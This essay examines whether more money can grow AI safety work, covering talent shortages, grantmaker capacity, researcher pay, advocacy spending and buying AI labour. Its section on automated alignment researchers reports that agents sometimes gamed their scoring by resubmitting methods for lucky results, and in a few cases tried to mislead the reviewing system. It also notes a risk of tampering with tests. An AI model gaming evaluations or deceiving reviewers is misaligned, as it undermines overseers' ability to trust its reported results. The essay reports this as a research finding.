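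People who hire for AI safety also disagree about where managers should come from. Clay thinks employers undervalue professional managers who move into the field in mid-career. A commenter with long hiring experience would rather teach a researcher to manage people, because teaching a manager enough technical knowledge to set priorities is harder. But that approach takes managers from the same small group of experienced researchers.

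Kidd, a founder who acknowledges a conflict of interest, believes AI safety has too few founders. Researchers often get more status and pay than founders, and people who worry about catastrophes may be less willing to take the risk of starting an organisation. Żurek suspects the field could use more founders but found no solid evidence of a shortage. Money can support incubators, and MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. But a commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* warned against pushing junior people into this role, because founders must make difficult judgements without a mentor and may not get clear feedback when they are wrong.

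Policy organisations want people who understand both AI and government. Teichman's interviewees said many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how regulation works or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Much of this knowledge comes only from working in government, so interviewees preferred placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks over standalone policy projects. A donor can pay for placements, but some government jobs also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. Żurek estimates that 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for policy work and produce several hundred fellows a year. At least a few of these programmes left places empty despite having plenty of applicants.

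### The dispute over rejected applicants

Thousands of people apply for AI safety work and fail to get in. Some critics conclude that the field has enough talent but too few jobs, or that employers choose badly.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* gives the most detailed evidence for this view. It draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and 7 with leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. A hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed immediately qualified to advance. Yet organisations left jobs open for months. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team. Several applicants had interviewers who were still learning how to assess the applicants' professions.

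Most of the 18 professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented. Recruiters also had reason to be cautious, because some applicants had tailored their CVs so closely to the job, probably with AI, that they could not discuss the experience they listed. At one organisation, people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. This suggests that many applicants who look qualified are not, but also that employers who screen by CV reject some qualified people.

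AI safety can also have too few senior people and too many applicants at the same time. The 18 professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, but it was in fields such as law, technology and government, and few could supervise AI safety research without retraining. Jobs for junior researchers are scarce partly because supervisors are. An organisation that hired more junior researchers without adding supervisors would have to give each one less attention.

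*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* divides rejected applicants into four groups. Some would have done well but missed out because the programme was full, some need more training, some applied for the wrong kind of work, and some are unlikely to succeed even with training. More places would help the first group immediately, while the others need courses, better advice or a different career. The size of each group is unknown, so it is unclear how much of the talent shortage rejected applicants could fill.

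The MATS results suggest that the first group is substantial, but much smaller than the total number of rejected applicants. Admitting the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would have increased offers by half. Mentors probably rank only as many people as they expect to need, so there may have been more good candidates among the 615 they reviewed but did not rank. In the older comment, Kidd also described many rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants then and has since become more selective.

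The critics are probably right that employers could choose better, and funding can help them do so fairly quickly. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, nearly all of those 2,000 hours go to unsuccessful applications. Organisations could share assessments or pay candidates for longer trials. One interviewee pointed to the former Presidential Management Fellowship in the United States, which used a single assessment that every federal agency recognised and gave successful candidates two paid years to find out where they fitted. AI safety has no single employer that could offer such a guarantee, but a group of organisations could agree to accept the same test.

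## The shortage of AI safety grantmakers

AI safety funders are short of experienced people too. Staff at several funders report having more money than their grantmakers can place well. If they are right, how much money AI safety can absorb this year depends partly on the working hours of a few dozen people.

### What a grantmaker does

Many grants start with an application. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals on AI governance, it first asked for an expression of interest that should take at most an hour to write. Applicants who passed this stage spent two to six hours on a full proposal, and a grantmaker then investigated the best ones. Coefficient usually gave new grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and considered a larger grant once it had seen results.

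The investigation covers the plan and the people. Applicants have reason to exaggerate their record, so grantmakers also ask former colleagues and independent experts about them, as 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* explains. The grantmaker then settles the budget, decides whether to attach conditions, and writes a recommendation for whoever approves the grant. After that, the grantmaker and grantee may talk every other week or only once a year until the renewal decision.

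Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, calls this passive grantmaking, although the grantmaker may substantially reshape a proposal. Active grantmaking starts with a gap instead of an application. The grantmaker works out which problems matter most and who already works on them, describes a project that would help, and persuades someone to run it. Hazell, who spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient, once suggested that a policy research group start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The group had already considered the idea, and decided to go ahead because of the suggestion and a grant.

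Some grants fall between the two. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) describes a researcher who asked Coefficient for $10,000 of computing power. Mendel, a grantmaker there, encouraged bigger plans. Their conversations led to a $1 million grant to the researcher and a colleague, who later founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that software is correct.

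Active grantmaking takes more time per dollar because much of the work happens before there is anyone to fund. Suppose a grantmaker spends 50 hours renewing a $10 million grant, and 400 hours choosing a gap, interviewing possible founders and launching a $2 million project (the hours are invented). The grantmaker moves $200,000 per hour on the renewal and $5,000 per hour on the new project. Some searches also end without a founder. But a new project can grow into a $10 million renewal, so a funder that looked only at dollars per hour would stop creating the grantees it needs later. New organisations can also start large. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

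Coefficient does this slower work because few people apply to do what it most wants to fund. Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) says that most of the field's gaps exist because Coefficient and other funders receive no promising applications to fill them. One such gap was work on better model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave.

### Evidence of a shortage

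In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The estimate took 20 minutes, and Hazell has little confidence in it. Adding programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raises the estimate to between 70 and 90.

Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote in May that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned. When it offered Mendel a job in 2024, it had no other candidates left for the post.

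These statements come from posts advertising jobs, so Coefficient's actions are better evidence. In January 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its request for AI governance proposals, which it had hoped to keep open indefinitely, and moved staff to active grantmaking. According to Muehlhauser, it would have preferred to do both. Hazell also regularly saw seemingly fundable proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them. But neither Muehlhauser nor Hazell estimates how many such proposals there were, or how much good they would have done.

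A year's delay also does less harm than losing the money. The unspent $30 million can earn a return and pay for grants later, unless the backlog keeps growing or the work comes too late to matter. Coefficient's leaders consider waiting so harmful because they think AI may transform society within a few years. A donor who expects slower AI progress has less reason to worry about unfilled posts.

### How much money each grantmaker handles

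If AI safety funders give away $1 billion a year, their 30 to 60 grantmakers each have to place an average of $17 million to $33 million. The table compares this with figures calculated in other ways, including one for GiveWell's research team in July 2026.

| Group | People | Dollars per person at $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety grantmakers, Hazell's narrow count | 30 to 60 | $17 million to $33 million |
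| AI safety grantmakers, Hazell's wider count | 70 to 90 | $11 million to $14 million |
| Coefficient's grants staff on AI teams | 43 | $23 million |
| GiveWell's research team | 79 | $13 million |

The figure of 43 is Manifund's, from November 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had another 10 people in its AI programme, so the worldwide total is probably now near or above the top of Hazell's narrow range. Giving has grown as well. The funders Manifund lists expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, so even 60 grantmakers would have to place about $31 million each.

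Hazell's narrow count of AI safety grantmakers leaves out leaders and advisers. On that count, an AI safety grantmaker handles more money than a GiveWell researcher, even though GiveWell can put $276 million into a single bed net programme. Much of the difference depends on who counts as a grantmaker, since GiveWell's figure covers its whole research team. On the wider count, the two fields are almost level.

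The jobs also differ. GiveWell's researchers spend much of their time on trial results, disease rates and costs, and they can reuse much of a malaria model from one country in the next. AI safety grantmakers have less data to analyse and rely more on their own judgement and the results of similar grants, so they can often decide sooner. But they can reuse little of what they learn about one research team when they assess the next. They may also have to find the people who will do the work, whereas GiveWell can usually fund a charity that already runs the programme.

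If AI safety giving rose to $10 billion a year and each grantmaker handled $30 million, the field would need more than 330 grantmakers. Starting from 45, the middle of Hazell's narrow range, the number would have to double every year for about three years. Coefficient has grown much more slowly. Hazell estimates that its programme staff for catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022 and grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between 2022 and 2025. At that pace, reaching 330 would take six and a half to nine years.

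However, the $30 million is not a fixed limit. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, or about $8 million for each of the 43 people on its AI grant teams. Larger grants made this possible. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. If each grantmaker could place $100 million a year, 100 people could handle $10 billion, but only if enough organisations could use such large grants well.

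### Scott Alexander's objection

In a comment replying to Muehlhauser, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study the behaviour and abilities of AI systems; MATS, a fellowship programme; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. At $10 million each, they could absorb $50 million, more than the $30 million minimum that Muehlhauser said a new hire would probably move. Alexander could not see why the money had to wait until someone was hired.

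Alexander had worked temporarily as a grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. SFF recruits part-time grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then recommend millions of dollars in grants. Alexander argued that if this works, grantmaking must be fairly easy and Coefficient should be able to do the same. If grantmaking is too hard for part-timers, he argued, SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

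Muehlhauser gave four reasons for such funding gaps, and two of them result from Coefficient's shortage of staff. Coefficient can't recheck every few months whether each grantee has found new uses for money, and some groups are waiting for a renewal or a larger grant that nobody has time to investigate. The other two reasons are that a group may want money from other funders and that its extra spending may fall below Coefficient's bar for funding.

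Muehlhauser replied that many SFF grantees already had money from Coefficient, and that private information made some of the others look less promising. New hires on Muehlhauser's team would also spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, while nearly all SFF grants respond to applications. This is a reasonable answer to Alexander's dilemma, because part-timers may choose well among applicants and still be unable to replace someone who spends months setting up a new organisation.

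But Muehlhauser did not say how much of the $50 million falls under each reason. If most of it was waiting for an investigation, a few weeks' work on five well-known groups could have moved more money than a new hire might in a year. If most of it fell below the bar, Coefficient was short of good projects as well as staff. Muehlhauser also reported "strong success" with active grantmaking but gave no success rate. Another commenter said that when money is plentiful and strong applicants are few, the value of extra grantmakers depends mainly on whether active grantmaking works. The commenter wanted much more evidence that it does.

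Coefficient has since moved some way towards Alexander's position. By September 2026 it had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It had also become more generous to grantees it already knew. Its $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers three years and is more than double its support over the previous four years.

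### The ratio of grantmakers to researchers

Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted the shortage because AI safety already has many grantmakers for its size. The commenter used rough estimates of 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or one grantmaker for every 28 people. If the average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would handle about three organisations. The actual workload should be lighter, because many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, and renewals for well-known groups should be quick.

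A Coefficient grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low. They said the ratio should instead compare grantmakers with the people who could work on AI safety if funded, since active grantmaking brings new people into the field. Grantmakers also help existing grantees plan and hire. The first commenter was not convinced, because almost anyone could count as a potential worker, and suggested that a lack of good projects might even be a reason for some grantmakers to leave and start their own.

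The ratio does show that current grantees don't need 300 grantmakers to supervise them. But $1 billion a year spread over 1,400 people would be more than $700,000 each, which is a lot even with large computing bills. Funders can't spend that much well just by renewing existing grants, so somebody has to create new organisations or help existing ones grow. Hazell thinks founding very ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking, and calls the choice between them close for someone who could do either at a senior level.

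### Lighter investigations

The quickest way to move more money is to spend less time on each grant. A grantmaker who halves that time can make twice as many grants of the same size. If the extra money would otherwise sit idle, this does more good in total as long as the average grant stays more than half as good as before, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes. For example, 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for AI safety.

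The sum looks worse if some grants do harm, because a harmful grant also cancels part of the good done by others. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash, or weak research that discredited a promising approach. A hurried grantmaker may fund a proposal that others turned down for good reasons. Light checks are therefore safer for renewals and well-known teams than for unfamiliar advocacy groups. Light checks can't produce applicants for neglected work, but they give grantmakers some time to look for such applicants.

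### Part-time grantmakers and regranting

Part-time grantmakers can move a lot of money per hour. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round, twelve recommenders handled about $35 million, or $2.9 million each (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). In 2026, twelve recommenders handled $63 million, or about $5.3 million each. SFF expects each recommender to spend 30 hours, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports sometimes spending several times as long (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Even at 100 hours each, the 2026 recommenders would have handled about $53,000 an hour, compared with $15,000 for a full-time grantmaker who moves $30 million in 2,000 hours.

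The comparison makes the part-timers look better than it should, because they mostly choose among applications that other people have already collected and screened. In the 2026 round, more than 200 applications remained after the first screening, too many for anyone to keep track of, and Mowshowitz thought the process was breaking down. The chief executive of the company that runs SFF's rounds later acknowledged delays and said that some grants the recommenders had supported did not go ahead.

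In July 2026 Oliver Habryka launched a platform meant to fix some of these problems. *Lightcone Commons* (2026) explains that evaluators don't have to look at every application, and that they earn 2% of the money given on their advice. Donors can also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants, which allows some active grantmaking between rounds. If the next round supports the same project, the first part of the new money refills that budget. By November the platform had fifteen evaluators and expected to move about $45 million in its first round, or $3 million per evaluator, though it had not yet published the results.

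Habryka goes further and rejects grantmaking as a specialised profession, arguing in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that full-time grantmakers do worse because they miss the experience of doing other work. Habryka has a stake in this question, but part-time work attracts people who would refuse a permanent job. One commenter on Mendel's post had sent Coefficient a list of about ten possible grantmakers, many of whom didn't want to give up research but would consider regranting, in which a funder gives individuals a budget to distribute as they see fit.

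Existing regranting schemes are small. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 22 regrantors who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, about a sixth of what one new grantmaker at Coefficient might give out in a year. The average grant is about $15,000. Such schemes are more useful for the time they save large funders than for the money they distribute, since a small grant takes nearly as much legal and administrative work as a large one. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes small grants. By November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000.

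### Hiring junior grantmakers

Many people want these jobs. Coefficient extended its deadline in May because it had too few applications, but it eventually received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Some commenters concluded that Coefficient had created the shortage by being too selective. But the number of applications is weak evidence of how many applicants would be good at the work.

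Muehlhauser agrees that general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. Four such hires on Muehlhauser's team directed large sums and helped to set strategy within 18 months. But the team can take on only a limited number before it needs more experienced managers, and the same limit slows the training of researchers. Supervision may be even harder in grantmaking. A manager can review a junior researcher's paper before it comes out, but Hazell points out that a busy manager will struggle to quickly check a junior grantmaker's judgement about a grant.

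Hazell also thinks Coefficient probably hired too slowly in the past. Mendel expected to lower the hiring bar slightly and feared that lowering it a lot would do long-term damage, but admitted that Coefficient might have struck the wrong balance. In mid-October 2026, a month after naming staff time as the main limit on its impact, Coefficient listed no open jobs on its careers page. It may have needed time to train its recent hires.

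Giving prospective grantmakers small budgets would be a cheaper way to test their ability than hiring them permanently. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post proposed that people start by making very small grants and get more money to distribute if they choose well. Funders could then judge candidates by their record instead of by an application, though it would take years to see which early grants had turned out well. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few training programmes for grantmakers, so a donor could also pay for more.

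### More independent funders

New funders give a project another chance if Coefficient rejects it or has no time to review it. At first, though, they tend to recruit people who already make grants, which spreads grantmakers across more funders without increasing the total number. Hazell left Coefficient for the Astralis Foundation, a newer funder that plans to move about $100 million in 2026. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grants at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by November Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor.

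Independent funders increase the total number of AI safety grantmakers when they bring in people from other fields. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. Manifund estimates that the fund will give about $40 million in 2026 with roughly one full-time employee. Zhang's investment background may have helped, since investors and grantmakers both have to judge teams based on little information.

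Funders could also get more from their existing grantmakers by sharing what they know with each other. A commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of Muehlhauser's four reasons applied to each group seeking money. SFF's part-timers could then fund the groups that were only waiting for an investigation, and look more carefully at those Coefficient had judged below its bar.

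## What money can buy when experienced people are scarce

Faster grantmaking moves money sooner but doesn't supply people to do the work. A donor who cannot find enough experienced AI safety researchers could offer higher salaries, pay to use AI systems for the work instead, or fund advocacy groups, which can hire from established industries such as lobbying and advertising.

### Higher pay

*Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer 2001) starts from the fact that spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average pay. If the number can't rise, extra money only raises pay.

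The elasticity of supply, ε, determines how extra salary spending is divided between hiring more researchers and raising pay. It is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. If everyone earns the same and salary spending is multiplied by s, the number of researchers is multiplied by s^(ε/(1+ε)) and their pay by s^(1/(1+ε)). The table shows the results for a hypothetical field of 100 researchers earning $200,000 each, whose salary budget doubles from $20 million to $40 million.

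| Elasticity of supply | Researchers | Average pay | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $400,000 | No additional researchers |
| 0.5 | 126 | $317,000 | $770,000 |
| 1 | 141 | $283,000 | $480,000 |
| 2 | 159 | $252,000 | $340,000 |

Each additional researcher costs more than a salary because the first 100 get a raise too.

There is some evidence that the supply of scientists and engineers is tight. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee 1998) compared scientists' pay in US survey data with government research spending. During the military build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending grew by 11% relative to the economy. According to Romer's account of the results, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be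 30% to 50% too high. Civil, chemical and mining engineers, who did little defence work, got no similar raise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. But companies that employed the same specialists as the defence industry had to pay them more, even if the companies received no government money.

Later work points the other way. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years, along with French firms. They used changes in defence spending, which mostly follow wars and politics, to separate the effect of government money from an industry's own prospects. A 10% increase in government-funded research led businesses to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. If the supply of researchers had been fixed, businesses should have cut back. An earlier abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note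 to Trump*, adds that firms employed more researchers and did not just pay them more.

Both findings can be right if specialists are scarce at first and people then move in from other industries and countries. For example, Romer reports that US doctorates in natural sciences and engineering rose from about 12,500 a year in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995. Those going to US citizens grew by only about 2,000, while those going to foreigners doubled to 9,000.

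AI safety is tiny compared with the AI industry, so it can probably hire many more machine learning engineers without raising market salaries. The supply of people who have already led AI safety research responds much less to pay. If funders bid against each other for them, most of the extra money will move people between safety organisations or make it harder for universities and governments to keep them. These studies cover large, old professions, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

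The Counterfactual, a blog, proposes hiring senior researchers away from AI companies' work on more capable models. It puts their usual pay at $500,000 to $1 million and argues that similar offers would attract enough of them to make a real difference, but it gives no evidence of how many would accept. Hiring 200 people at those rates would cost $100 million to $200 million a year, excluding computing costs. Many of them could become supervisors sooner than new graduates could. Giving 1,000 existing staff a $100,000 raise each would add another $100 million a year. The raises might stop some people from leaving but would not add researchers.

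### Persuading scientists to change direction

Research money can also draw established scientists into a new subject, but doing so is expensive. Kyle Myers, an economist, studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited proposals on particular topics. Scientists cared much more about how close a topic was to their earlier work than about how much money the NIH offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the topic was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

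Getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of Myers's working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers considers this a small change. At that price, $100 million a year would slightly redirect 100 scientists. But the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), reports that the scientists who pursued these grants seemed to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

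Getting researchers to change topics probably costs less in AI safety than in biology. A biologist may need new equipment and staff, while a machine learning researcher can often use the same skills and computers. The finding that researchers move more readily to topics close to their own is likely to apply to AI safety better than the price does. A researcher who already works on computer security or on testing AI systems should need less persuading than someone who works on making models faster. People are also easier to redirect early in their careers, but at that stage they need supervision, which AI safety lacks.

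The US government doubled the NIH's budget over a few years, ending in 2003. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* reports no dramatic increase in high-quality research and finds that the doubling made some problems worse for younger scientists. Universities had hired many of them on salaries that depended on grants. When the growth ended, more researchers had to compete for limited money.

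Funding for AI safety is growing faster than the NIH's did, and fellowships are bringing in many young researchers. Donors could protect them from a similar shock by funding jobs for longer. Paying 200 researchers $300,000 a year costs $60 million for one year and $300 million for five. The longer commitment would use more money at the start without requiring more people, and might persuade some people to leave secure jobs. But it would not increase the amount of research done each year, and would make moving money away from weak projects harder.

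Romer recommended paying for training, including more generous fellowships for graduate students, instead of subsidising employers. AI safety donors already fund the first few months of training on a large scale. The closest equivalent to his proposal now would be to fund a junior researcher's pay for several years, plus a senior researcher's time to supervise them.

### Buying AI labour

Buying computers is easier than hiring researchers. Romer considered this as a defence of research subsidies but noted that equipment made up only 5% to 7% of university research spending. Computing is a much larger cost in AI safety. MATS, for example, budgets almost as much for a fellow's computing as for the stipend. Until recently, though, people still had to design and run the experiments.

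AI agents can now do much of this for some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

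Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code for rule-breaking, and the agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one advanced chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests and combined the scores using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model's result on every test to score above zero. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

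For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each given up to eight hours, proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and those did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems with good tests, experienced guidance may not be a bottleneck.

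The results are promising for AI safety but less promising as a way to spend a lot of money, because the work is cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Excluding the chips used for training, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, which is less than the $1,200 one person would earn in an eight-hour day.

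Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment, which cost more because the total includes model training. Agents did 800 hours of research on how a weaker AI model can train a stronger one, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. They closed 97% of the performance gap between a strong model trained on the weaker model's answers and one trained on correct answers. At that price, $100 million would pay for more than 5,500 similar projects, or run about 520 agents continuously for a year.

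A donor would need people to choose that many projects and check the results. Suppose a senior researcher spends 16 hours setting up and checking each $18,000 project (the hours are invented). A full-time researcher could then handle 125 projects a year, which would cost $2.25 million. If 200 senior researchers each gave a quarter of their time to this, they could use about $110 million a year. This is much more than they could spend on junior staff with the same hours, but their time would still limit spending. Cheaper agents would lower the figure, while longer experiments on larger models would raise it.

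Checking matters because the agents sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods they reported as best involved cheating. They warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection might tamper with the tests or choose only its best-looking results.

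Lack of access to unreleased models may also limit what donors can fund. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version's safety score rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This experiment is much closer to the work that matters most for powerful AI, but an outside donor cannot buy access to an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic also has its own money to pay for such research.

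### AI systems still struggle to judge research

Many AI safety questions, such as which risks future systems will pose, have no agreed test. For these, somebody has to decide which ideas deserve time and whether the results mean anything. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well AI models can decide which ideas deserve time.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score them. The researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experienced researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time.

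Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 AI models, agreeing with the researcher 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, this result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and one model out of 19 might do that well by luck. The other 18 were all close to chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at a low effort setting, but it did not consistently help the other models that Baig and colleagues tested at different effort settings.

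The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

A deeper weakness of the test is that nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies only to unusually clear cases. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong also calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models seemed to have no web search. More time might have improved both sets of judgements.

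Together, the two studies suggest that donors can already buy a lot of useful work on problems that someone has turned into a test. This would help even if AI systems never learned to judge proposals. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, so handing the measurable problems to agents would free researchers for the others. Building good tests also becomes a more valuable use of experienced people's time, since each test can keep many agents busy.

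Cheap AI labour may not help junior researchers. Employers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code. Junior engineers often accept poor code that someone has to rewrite later. Cheap AI labour could therefore increase demand for senior people, who are already the hardest to find.

A more ambitious idea is to save money for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and improve very quickly. Donors would then buy enormous amounts of AI labour for safety work, which could in principle absorb almost any sum. At $4 an hour per agent, $10 billion would keep about 285,000 agents running for a year.

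The idea depends on several things that donors cannot control. AI companies would have to sell their best systems to outsiders just when their own researchers most wanted to use them, and the price might be much higher. Donors would also have to trust the AI systems to judge safety work, or have enough people to check it. If AI systems became good at judging research before they became dangerous, the shortage of experienced people would matter much less and saving could pay off. If not, the money might arrive too late to help. Donors could learn more by funding larger trials now, especially on problems where people can compare the systems' conclusions with their own.

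### Advocacy and political work

The Counterfactual argues that media campaigns and politics can use billions of dollars, but that AI safety research cannot, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. Film studios, advertising agencies and campaign consultants already know how to spend large budgets, so a donor can hire them without building a new profession. The post also argues that safety research will achieve little unless laws require AI companies to use it.

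The same post describes advocacy as badly short of money. It reports that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than 300 times the $310,000 spent by the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety. This compares a whole industry with a single group. It also counts $65 million that Meta is spending on state elections and $125 million held by a super PAC that the post links to OpenAI. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

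These amounts total just under $300 million, so a donor could match all of them for much less than the billions The Counterfactual proposes. Media could absorb more money. According to the post, making and marketing a blockbuster film costs $200 million to $300 million, and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion.

It is harder to show that the money would work. The Counterfactual points out that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent about $5 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as the year before, and that the US government then weakened its limits on chip exports. The timing doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change. If it did, the example suggests that a few million dollars and good access can be enough, so it isn't evidence that billions are needed.

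The audience for a film is also hard to predict. *The AI Doc*, a documentary with an Oscar-winning director and very good reviews, sold roughly 64,000 tickets in the US, for about $713,000. *The Social Dilemma*, about social media, reached 100 million households through Netflix. The Counterfactual concludes that donors should fund films made for streaming. But reaching people is only the first step. In a spring 2026 poll of American voters that the post cites, AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living.

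US tax law limits how foundations can fund this work. A private foundation must pay a 20% tax on any money it spends on lobbying, and further penalties can follow. The same tax applies to spending to influence elections. A foundation can give unrestricted support to a charity that does some lobbying, but most large charities that use the standard spending test can spend no more than $1 million a year on it. Foundations have more freedom to fund research and public education, which could include many films about AI.

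Individuals can give unlimited amounts to super PACs and to social welfare organisations, which may lobby without a fixed limit, but they cannot deduct these gifts from their taxable income. Political work therefore suits a living donor's own money better than money already in a foundation, and a donor who may want to fund it should decide before giving everything to a foundation.

Experienced people are scarce in policy as well, since few job candidates have worked in government. The employers MATS interviewed also valued candidates who could work with people they disagreed with, accept partial wins and persist through slow procedures.

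Contract lobbyists can fill part of the gap. The Counterfactual reports that one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, so many know the subject, although many already have clients in the industry. An advertising agency can buy airtime and test messages. But both need a client who understands AI well enough to choose which law to seek and to recognise a bad compromise. A large campaign for the wrong bill could do more harm than a small one, and a campaign that associated AI safety with one party could make later laws harder to pass.

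Donors can test advocacy before spending heavily on it. One commenter on The Counterfactual's post suggested asking a funder for $1 million to run focus groups and trials for six months, then returning with a plan to spend $100 million. Such trials could measure whether a message makes people more likely to call their representatives or change their vote, but not whether Congress would act.

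## What additional AI safety funding has achieved so far

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours, and they expect to give more than 100 times as much in 2026. Despite this growth, it is hard to tell how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls, because most of the evidence consists of funders' opinions about their own grants. Opinions about what limits the field have also changed several times.

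### Changing views of what limits the field

In 2015, 80,000 Hours argued that several important causes, including AI safety, needed good people more than money. Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety that year and faced the same shortage of people. It also lacked a clear strategy, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

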